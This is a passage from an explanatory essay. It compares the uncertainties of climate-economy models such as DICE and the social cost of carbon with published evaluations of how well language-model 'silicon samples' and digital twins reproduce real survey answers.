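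Yet the choice of damage function can determine the policy. Weitzman considered a greenhouse-gas concentration of 750 parts per million, roughly where the gradual policies that some models recommended would lead. He calculated about a 19% chance that this would eventually cause at least 6°C of warming. Under his damage function, 6°C of warming halves consumption, so the chance of losing at least half of consumption is also about 19%. Under the DICE function, it is about 0.1%.

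Barrage and Nordhaus themselves warned against this kind of extrapolation, writing that their function is not well suited to warming above 4°C. Their newer estimate for 3°C is very close to Weitzman's, but extending their curve to 6°C despite this warning would give a loss of about 12%, a quarter of his estimate. We can therefore infer very little about losses at 6°C from the agreement at 3°C.

### Facts and value choices in one number

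The last step in DICE compares losses at different dates, and it needs a different sort of input. The warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide is a fact, even if scientists are unsure of it. But nobody can measure how much weight a government should give to people living in 2126. In its simplest form, economists' formula for the discount rate is

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the yearly discount applied to well-being just because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

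Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1. Nordhaus set them at 1.5% and 2, to match market data. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's discount rate is about 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $138,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

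Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, and Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, points out that each would have reached roughly the other's answer by using the other's inputs. Those inputs included different estimates of damage and of the cost of cutting emissions. Readers who see only the two final figures can't tell how much of the disagreement is scientific and how much is ethical.

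Later work better separates the effect of the discount rate from that of the evidence on damage. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) starts from DICE's $44 a ton and replaces the inputs in stages. New climate and economic projections with a 3% discount rate raise the figure to $59, and new damage functions raise it to $80. Discount rates below 3% raise it further, and overall the lower discount rate accounts for more of the increase than the new evidence on damage. Estimates still vary widely. In *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), the cost ranges from $84 to $1,800 a ton depending on the discount rate and the path of warming, and using Nordhaus's damage function reduces each figure to slightly less than a third.

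### Pindyck's charge and the replies

In a 2013 paper, Pindyck argues that we learn "very little" about climate policy from these models. He says modellers can choose so many inputs freely that they can get almost any result they want, and that the models give an illusory impression of knowledge and precision.

He finds problems with the models' physics as well as their economics. Warming sets off feedbacks that cause more warming. If a doubling of carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by λ₀ without feedbacks, and f is the strength of the feedbacks, the final warming is λ₀ / (1 − f). If λ₀ is 1.2°C, the final warming is 3°C when f is 0.6 and 6°C when f is 0.8, so a modest error in f becomes a large error in the predicted warming.

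Pindyck says modellers have neither theory nor data for the damage function. Nordhaus supported his figures by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, but the panel had taken its figures from a survey of models like his. It is also unclear whether warming reduces each year's output, as DICE assumes, or slows growth, as some studies find. If warming cut annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, the economy after a century would be about 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

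Some modellers deal with the uncertainty by drawing inputs at random from probability distributions and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck objects that nobody knows the right distributions. He took three plausible distributions of future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid the warming.

The defenders accept much of this. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributes most of the uncertainty to gaps in the science, which would affect any other method too. He also distinguishes models like DICE from more detailed ones, which examine ways of cutting emissions or particular effects of warming and don't necessarily add all the damage into one total. Pindyck's criticism of damage functions applies much less to these detailed models.

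Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reply from the regulator's point of view. An agency weighing the costs and benefits of a fuel standard has to put some value on carbon, because leaving it out amounts to setting that value at zero. In 2008, after regulators had left carbon out of their analysis as too uncertain, a federal appeals court wrote that its value is "certainly not zero". Pindyck would rather ask a panel of experts to judge the chance and cost of a catastrophe, but Metcalf and Stock doubt that a panel forbidden to use the models could produce an estimate others could replicate.

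They are right that regulators need a number, but Pindyck is also right that the models' numbers are less precise than they appear. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Pindyck wanted strong climate policy as insurance against catastrophe and was open to a carbon tax at the government's own figure as a rough starting point.

### What American governments did with the number

The official American estimate began as a range. From 2010 a working group of federal agencies ran three models, including DICE, 150,000 times for each of three discount rates. Metcalf and Stock report that its 2016 results for a ton emitted in 2020 averaged $12 at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%, with a fourth figure of $123 for an unusually bad outcome. Agencies reported all four figures but treated the 3% average as the central one. A 2014 bill in Congress would have set the starting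 rate of a carbon fee at the central estimate.

That is over-trust of a sort, since a tax rate doesn't show the uncertainty in the estimate behind it. However, Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation that the social cost of carbon had decided. Officials seem to have used it mostly to support rules they already had other reasons to adopt, which is close to what Pindyck meant by a veneer.

The standing of the social cost of carbon also changed with the government. President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017 (*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, Issues in Science and Technology). The Biden administration later used values as high as $190 a ton. In 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to leave climate damage out of their analyses unless the law required it (*Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, The Daily Climate).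 When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal carbon limits on power plants that year, its analysis did not put a dollar value on the resulting climate damage (*EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, E&E News).

By 2026 the EPA was using the language of the models' critics. In January it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because, it said, its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). In 2024 the agency had estimated that those benefits were worth up to $670 million for one rule on power-plant turbines. The final rule had no estimate, E&E News reported in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.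 Such estimates draw on decades of health research and far more data than DICE has for 6°C of warming. False precision is a good reason to publish a range, but omitting the estimate leaves the benefit out of the comparison with costs.

The EPA kept using figures that supported its plans. In February 2026 it repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. One version of its accounts shows a net benefit of almost $800 billion from the repeal but counts only the first two and a half years of fuel purchases, according to E&E News's *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the repeal will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. A government with that much freedom to choose the inputs can produce an estimate that supports either side.

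### Which lessons carry over to simulated publics

In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where there are no unknown influences. An aquifer is an open system, so its modeller has to estimate some of the inputs and may leave out something that affects the water. As with Schelling's model of segregation, a good match with observations doesn't prove the model right. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that successful predictions can confirm a model to a degree, but they thought models were most useful for challenging existing ideas.

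A city's opinion is also an open system, but researchers can observe it far more easily than the economy of a much hotter world, so a simulated poll is much easier to validate than a damage function at 6°C. If a silicon sample estimates support for the entry fee at 42%, a pollster can check that within weeks. This advantage shrinks when the simulation is meant to predict how residents will behave after five years of the fee, or what they would think after long deliberation. A record of accurate toplines would then resemble the agreement between the two damage functions at 3°C.

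The best argument for using an imperfect model is also weaker here, because public preferences are easier to check. Metcalf and Stock could say that a rough number was better than zero because nobody can measure the next century's climate damage. A council that wants to know what residents think of a fee can survey them, if it is willing to pay.

In 2020 Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature* on how to make models serve society. They asked modellers to test how far results depend on the assumptions, and to avoid adding detail that brings more uncertainty than accuracy. They also wanted modellers to admit that their own interests and choice of tools affect the results, and to say plainly what they don't know. They warned that giving prominence to a single number can lead people to overlook other explanations and estimates.

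All of this applies to simulated publics, but some of it is harder to do. The damage function in DICE is one short equation, so Weitzman could identify it as the weak point, replace it and recalculate. A language model has no such equation for what electricians think about road charges. Its users can still vary the wording, the personas and the model, and publish every result, much as the working group published a figure for each discount rate.

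The value choices are also harder to see in a simulated public than in DICE. In DICE they are parameters with names and numerical values, so Stern and Nordhaus could argue about them openly. In a simulated public they include whom to simulate, how to word the question, and how the developer post-trained the model, which has already influenced the answers.

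## Comparing simulated answers with real surveys

Researchers have been checking silicon samples against real surveys since 2022, and the first results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3's simulated votes in three presidential elections with the votes that people reported to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research. Argyle's team also measured how strongly different answers were linked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated links differed from the real ones by 0.026 on average.

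The backstories included party and ideology, though, which are enough to guess how most Americans vote. Simulated and real votes matched much less closely among people who leaned towards neither party.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) first asked nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys without giving them personas. They compared the probability each model gave each answer with the responses of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't eliminate the difference. Widowed people and people over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst.

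Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT personas from the ANES and had it rate its feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from one simulated person to another. Estimates of how traits affect ratings, such as how much warmer churchgoers feel towards a group than similar people who don't go to church, often differed significantly from the real estimates. The simulated data would therefore have been fairly safe for estimating averages, but could have led a researcher to publish false explanations of them. Small changes of wording shifted the answers, and the same prompt gave different answers three months later, a shift that a software update can cause even when public opinion hasn't changed.

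### How far off ordinary polls are

Human polls are wrong too, so the error of a simulated poll means little without a comparison. Part of a poll's error is luck in who gets picked. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p supports something, the typical size of this error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a poll of 1,000 people who split evenly, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters roughly double it to get the margin of error, which is about 3 points here. In 19 polls out of 20, the result should fall within that margin of the true figure. Pew Research Center gives a margin of 1.8 points for its June 2026 survey of 3,488 people.

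Studies of simulated publics usually report the average error rather than the margin of error. For the same poll, the average error is much smaller than the margin. A random sample of 1,000 has an average error of about 1.3 points on an evenly split question, so a simulation with an average error of 3 points is more than twice as inaccurate, although it may seem to fall within the poll's margin of error.

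The formula leaves out bias, including the effect of low response rates. Comparing polls with election results reveals some of this bias. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races in 2026, averages of human polls missed the margin between the two main candidates by 6.4 points, while synthetic data missed it by 8.3. An error of 6.4 points in the margin is 3.2 points in each candidate's share. Most other questions have no election result to check against, so researchers compare the simulation with a human poll and treat the poll as correct. A model that has learned from published polls may share their biases, which this comparison can't detect.

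### Verasight's four tests

Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. It has also published its prompts, question wording and errors in unusual detail, which lets readers check some of its conclusions.

In the first test, the firm described 1,500 of its real respondents to GPT-4o-mini and asked it three questions. The simulated figure for approval of President Trump was about four points off. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the model put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't know". Errors reached 30 points in small subgroups.

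In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to improve their estimates by giving the model each person's voting record and view on tariffs, and by switching to GPT-5. Their estimate of the congressional vote improved, but their estimate of Trump's approval got worse. A survey regression weights new information to best fit the respondents' actual answers, whereas a language model weights it according to its training on other text, which may give it far too much weight.

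For the third test, in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. They compared simulated and real answers to 52 of them, on subjects from health care to technology, and found an average error of 14.5 percentage points across 305 answer options. That error is large, because with about six options per question, the average option gets only 17% of the answers. About 43% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the real survey. This figure is the average error multiplied by the number of options per question, then halved because each misplaced answer counts twice, once where there are too many answers and once where there are too few.

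In the fourth test, the firm tried to build the best simulation it could, with census-based personas and a probability for every option. The average error fell to 6.6 points across 16 mostly political questions. The table shows eight of these questions with the same conversion applied.

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
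| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of money? | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Would consider a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Heard about the strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

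The results at the top of the table are impressive. Morris and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 from their real interviews and found that these would have missed by nearly as much as the simulation did. But the simulation is most accurate on questions that pollsters already ask every week, where it is least needed.

### Why more simulated people don't help

An average error of 6.6 points is about what you would get on an evenly split question from a random sample of 37 people. The comparison has a limit, because a pollster with 37 respondents can interview another thousand and a simulation has no equivalent remedy. Total error combines bias and noise:

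typical error = √(bias² + noise²).

More respondents reduce only the noise. With an invented bias of 6.5 points and an evenly split question, the typical errors are these.

| Respondents | Poll with no bias | Poll with a bias of 6.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 6.5 points |

Verasight's average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7 over the same range, closely matching the right-hand column. A company could truthfully report a 1.4-point margin of sampling error for a poll of 5,000 simulated people, but customers couldn't use that figure to judge how accurate the poll was.

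Combining several models might help if their biases differed, since some errors would then cancel. When Morris and colleagues combined GPT with Claude, Anthropic's model, the overall error hardly changed, which suggests that the two share many biases.

### A better result from market research

The most favourable large comparison comes from consumer products. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) worked with PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, to test simulated shoppers for Colgate-Palmolive. They compared the simulated answers with 9,300 human responses from 57 Colgate-Palmolive surveys on personal care products. Because the surveys were private, the models are unlikely to have seen the results.

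When the researchers asked the model directly for a rating from 1 to 5, the spread of ratings was unrealistic. So they had it write a sentence about whether the persona would buy the product, then measured how similar that sentence was in meaning to each of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. A lukewarm sentence might be scored as a 50% chance of a 3, a 30% chance of a 4 and smaller chances of the other ratings.

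Even two samples of real shoppers don't agree perfectly about which products are most appealing, so the researchers used the level of agreement between human samples as their benchmark. The simulation reached 90% of that level. For example, if two human samples correlated at 0.80, the simulated scores would correlate with the human ones at 0.72. The spread of ratings was also fairly realistic, scoring above 0.85 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.85 means that, at some rating, the simulated share of people who chose that rating or lower differs from the real share by 15 percentage points.

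This is good evidence that a company can use simulated shoppers to decide which toothpaste ideas deserve a human test. But the study compared the simulated shoppers' stated intentions with those of real people, so it didn't test whether anyone would buy the product. It also covered only one familiar kind of product that people have reviewed many times, whereas a proposed road charge has no reviews from people who have paid it. Even for toothpaste, the earlier failure to predict what people would pay for unusual flavours suggests that the method may work less well on truly new products.

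### Pew's test and the differences between groups

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published the most important independent test of how well AI simulates political and social opinion. Pew conducts polls for a living, but it is a non-profit and doesn't sell them to clients. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) built digital twins from survey respondents' profiles and compared the twins' answers with those of high-quality polls. They concluded that such synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, though Pew says AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time.

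Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A left-leaning bias, which is often suspected in models, would explain the errors about Republicans. It would explain the errors about Black adults less well, since they mostly vote Democratic, unless the model represents them as more uniformly liberal than they are.

The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* supports this kind of explanation. The twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look nearly universal when real people were divided. A council planning an entry fee might see almost all drivers opposed and give up on a compromise that a third of them would have accepted, which could be worse than an error in the total.

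In December, a wider comparison of groups, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), tested three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys on subjects from crime to education. The models' persona-based answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

A simulation can fail that test by exaggerating the gap between groups or by getting the overall average wrong. Suppose 56% of bus passengers and 44% of drivers support the fee, and the groups are the same size, so the average is 50%. Using that average for both groups gives an error of 6 points for each. A simulation that predicts 65% and 35% has the right average but exaggerates the gap, so it is off by 9 points for each group. One that predicts 64% and 52% has the right gap, but its average is too high, so it is off by 8 points for each group. Both errors are larger than 6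 points, so both simulations fail.

Someone using a simulation to avoid doing a survey also wouldn't have the survey average, so the comparison is a little unfair as a test of what they should do. But Ratto's other results make it hard to attribute the models' errors to the total alone. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different directions on the same question. Across all questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, which raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

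### Exaggerated in one study, compressed in another

Verasight's fourth test seems to contradict Pew's. Morris and colleagues found that simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The answers within each party were too close to an even split.

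Both results can come from the same model, depending on how the researcher turns its estimates into answers. Suppose 60% of bus passengers and 40% of drivers support the entry fee, the groups are equal in size, and a persona contains nothing else. If each persona gives its likeliest answer, every bus passenger supports the fee and every driver opposes it. If the researcher asks for probabilities and the model is too cautious, the estimates move towards 50%. A simple way to write this is

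stated support = 50 + s × (true support − 50),

where s is 1 for accurate estimates and 0.5 for estimates that are halfway to an even split.

| | Bus passengers | Drivers | Gap | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Likeliest answer for each persona | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Probabilities, with s = 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50% |

The topline is right every time. Real profiles include more than one trait, so taking the likeliest answer seldom produces 100%, but it pushes results in that direction. It also eliminates minority answers, and this may have happened to the "don't know" answers in Verasight's first test.

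The nearly universal answers in Pew's study fit this explanation. They would also fit a model that is too confident about what a group such as Republicans thinks. Such a model would exaggerate differences even if it gave probabilities.

Verasight's compression may also have a cause that has little to do with the language model. Morris and colleagues predicted each persona's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. Suppose half the people in a demographic group are Republicans and half voted for Trump. In reality, perhaps nine in ten of those Republicans voted for him. If the simulation assigns party and vote independently, only about half of its Republicans will have voted for him. The language model then has to answer for many Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, and middling opinions would be right for them.

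This would explain why the simulation overstated the divisions within each party but not those among Black voters, young people or graduates, a difference that puzzled Morris and colleagues. Race, age and education came from real census records, so their links with each other were intact. The firm found that its predicted traits missed the real distributions by about 3.6 points, but it checked national totals, which can be right even when the links between traits are lost. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the complete profiles of real respondents and seeing whether the parties still drift towards the middle.

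The method of collecting answers can't be the full explanation, because Ratto found in a single study that the models compressed differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others.

### What causes the errors

The simplest explanation is that models do well on questions whose answers appeared in their training text. This fits the good results on Trump's approval, which thousands of published polls have measured, and the bad result on the strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. Morris and colleagues add that party loyalty and past votes almost determine the answers to the easiest questions. This helps explain why the simulation did better on a recent military operation in Iran than on statehood for Washington, D.C., an older question on which fewer people have a settled view.

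Neither explanation works for deportation. It is a partisan subject that pollsters ask about constantly, and the error was 9.2 points.

Verasight's instructions to GPT-5.4 may partly explain the largest errors in the test. The firm told the model that many Americans have never considered certain policy questions, and that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who don't follow the news. Its four examples were budget choices, third parties, deportation and statehood for Washington, D.C. Those subjects produced four of the five largest errors. The firm may have added the warning because the model was already doing badly on them, but deportation is an odd example of an issue Americans haven't thought about.

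The instructions also gave a range of 2% to 5% for "don't know" answers on presidential approval and vote choice, the model's two best questions. The researchers had therefore supplied an approximate value for one of the three numbers the model had to estimate on each. This was a sensible use of what pollsters know, but the model's success on these questions was partly due to the researchers' help.

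Other changes to the prompt had large effects in both directions. Having the model reason about each persona before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Adding a summary of the news made the answers to most questions less accurate, because the model applied the national picture in the summary to every persona, which shrank the differences between them. A user can only tell whether a new instruction helps or hurts by comparing the results with a human survey.

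Language models also tend to choose an option because of its position or letter. Suppose a model's estimate of support would be 60% without this bias, but whichever option is listed first gains 15 percentage points. The estimate is then 75% when "support" is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. Averaging the two recovers the 60% and requires only a second call to the model.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models without personas. When they randomised the order of the answer options, the models' answers moved towards an even spread over the options, whatever the model's size. The models seemed to represent some groups better than others mainly because those groups' real answers were more evenly spread. This is a serious objection to earlier comparisons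 that used a fixed order, including parts of the work by Santurkar and colleagues, although a detailed persona gives a model much more information.

Santurkar and colleagues found that post-training on human ratings moved models' answers towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. One model put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to some questions, including one about approval of President Biden. Jang and colleagues similarly found that post-training worsened OLMo-2's sampling.

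The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest caution about returning to models without post-training. A model can spread its answers evenly because it lacks information about public opinion. Those answers would look realistic on questions that divide the public, but would be badly wrong on the rest. With less post-training, simulated answers may understate differences that they now exaggerate.

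A model may also stereotype, relying too heavily on what is typical of a group. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) looked for distortions of this kind across whole sets of opinions, comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, an academic survey of Americans, on 52 attitudes. One measure was how much of the variation in all 52 attitudes a single underlying scale could account for. If everyone held either every liberal view or every conservative view, the scale would account for nearly all of it, and you could predict a person's view of gun control from their view of taxes. Real people's views don't line up so neatly, and many people want both lower taxes and stricter gun laws. The simulated personas did not reproduce the real structure.

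Ratto's results give perhaps the clearest sign of stereotyping. On specific questions, the models exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, but erased differences in access to services and other lived experience. One plausible reason is that people write a lot about what graduates or women supposedly think, and much less about which of them can't get a doctor's appointment. In the entry fee example, a simulation with this fault would give the electrician strong opinions about environmentalists but leave out the fact that no bus runs to his first job of the day.

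## Simulating particular people

A digital twin's prompt contains what one real person has told researchers, so the model has less to fill in with what is typical of a group. A two-hour interview with the electrician, for example, would probably bring up the missing bus. Researchers can also check a twin's answers one by one by asking the person the same questions.

### Interviews with a thousand people

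In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built language-model agents to simulate 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script began with the person's life story and went on to family, work, health, money, religion, politics and the police. The interviewer also made up about 80 follow-up questions per person. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they remembered.

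To get each answer from a twin, the researchers give a language model the whole transcript, tell it to imitate the person, and add the question with its answer options.

The participants also took a set of tests: 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a 44-item personality questionnaire, five economic games played for real money, and five published experiments. Two weeks later they took the tests again. The twins took the same tests, and the researchers compared each twin's results with those of the person it simulated.

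Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, because the participant mentioned it while talking about something else. For about another four in ten, the model can reason from related information in the transcript. A full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

### What the 85% figure means

The study is best known for the finding that twins reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The twins chose the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time. The people chose the same answer as before 81.25% of the time. The normalised accuracy is the first figure divided by the second:

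68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable because if people change their answers from one fortnight to the next, even an excellent twin will miss some of them. But the twins were wrong on almost a third of the questions, so the 85% is not the share they got right, though it is easy to misread it that way.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose a woman says yes to a certain question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always says yes will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is about 110% (0.9 / 0.82).

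The bigger problem is that many survey questions have one very common answer, and a model can score well by guessing it. A 2026 revision of the study shows how much this matters. Park and colleagues reran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 questions that were too close to something in the interview. Without those questions, the twins built on the older GPT-4o had a normalised accuracy of 83%. They also tested twins given both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. In the last column of the table, guessing the most common answer scores 0% and matching the person's own consistency scores 100%.

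| Source of the answer | Matches the person | Normalised | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic twins appear about three-quarters as accurate as the real person, but they barely beat giving the most common answer to every question. Interviews look valuable by the same comparison, because they close half of the gap between that baseline and the real person. A standard statistical classifier needed about 200 other participants' real answers to each question to match the interview-based agents. The two-hour interviews could have been shorter, since accuracy fell by only about two points when the researchers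 deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

The revision also has the best evidence that a twin can avoid stereotyping. Demographic twins agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the uninformed simulation (64%).

Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They collected the data and did the first analysis before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

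### Five hundred answers instead of an interview

*Twin-2K-500*, the Columbia University dataset, uses questionnaires instead of the interview. Its 2,058 participants each spent nearly two and a half hours on tests, including ones of personality, reasoning, financial knowledge and attitudes to risk. Olivier Toubia and his colleagues built the twins from these answers and held back 88 questions from well-known experiments on judgement and a study of whether people would buy 40 products at various prices. Participants answered those questions twice, two to four weeks apart.

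Since many of the answers were numbers, the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 83%. By this measure, people scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers and the twins scored about 72%. Dividing the twins' score by people's own gives the widely quoted normalised accuracy of 88%.

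Because the scoring gives partial credit, a twin can score fairly well with no information about the person. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that always answers 4 is off by 1.71 steps on average and scores 71%. The original tests should therefore have compared the 88% figure with scores for simpler personas, but they didn't.

### The funhouse-mirrors study

Toubia and a larger group made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same participants back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The 1,784 people who took part answered questions on topics including hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person's digital twin.

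| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The correlation measures whether twins differ from each other in the same way as the people they simulate. For example, if one participant is warmer towards hiring algorithms than another, her twin should be warmer than the other's twin. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no match. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but added almost nothing to accuracy. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

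They describe five distortions, including too little variation, stereotyping and uneven accuracy across groups. The twins varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the people they were meant to simulate. They were least accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people far from the middle in their politics or in how often they attended religious services.

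The other two distortions concern the content of the answers. The twins gave more favourable answers about people and technology than the participants did. They were more likely to say that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Their answers were also too rational and too well informed. They answered factual questions almost perfectly and often didn't make the usual human errors of judgement. In famous experiments, however, the twins could show the error more strongly than people did, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of it.

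The correlation was lower than average on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

### How high accuracy can go with low correlation

An invented example shows how the same twins can have 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20. Five residents rate the entry fee from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and two companies each build a twin of every resident.

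| Resident | Real answer | Company A's twin | Company B's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shopkeeper | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Nurse | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Student | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| **Average** | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 80% |
| **Correlation across people** | | 0 | 0.97 |

Each company's twins are off by six steps in total, or 1.2 per resident, which is a fifth of the scale. But Company A's twins give no information about which residents like the fee more than others, while Company B's twins rank the residents almost perfectly but score them all too high.

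Park and colleagues originally reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but they had calculated a different kind. For each person, they compared the twin's scores with the person's across several tests. In the economic games, a twin can do well on this measure mostly by predicting which games lead people to give more money, a pattern that nearly everyone shares. Their revision gives both kinds of correlation. By the original measure, demographic twins scored 0.56 on the games and interview twins 0.48. When the researchers tested how well the twins predicted which participants gave more within each game, the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.11. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at only 0.44, so human inconsistency explains some of the shortfall. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which reruns the Twin-2K-500 tests with six newer models, keeps the two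 kinds of correlation separate, and every study of twins probably should.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Even when the comparison is across people, the interview twins in the revision correlated with the people they simulated at 0.56 on personality traits, 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.65 on yes-or-no questions, all far higher than 0.20. The last two figures estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, so they run somewhat higher than ordinary correlations.

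The most likely reason is the subject matter. The GSS asks about religion, work and long-held opinions, much of which comes up when people talk about their lives for two hours. The Columbia studies mostly asked for reactions to something new. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on real answers to each question from up to 650 participants, and its correlation stayed below 0.29, so no method was going to do very well with that information. A resident's view of an entry fee would depend on both a settled opinion about cars and taxes and a fresh reaction to the particular scheme.

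### Newer models

Better language models have helped in one of these studies but not in the other. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of the interview twins from 65.6% to 69.4% and that of the demographic twins from 56.2% to 60.4%, so the advantage of an interview stayed at roughly nine points. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results, a correlation of 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

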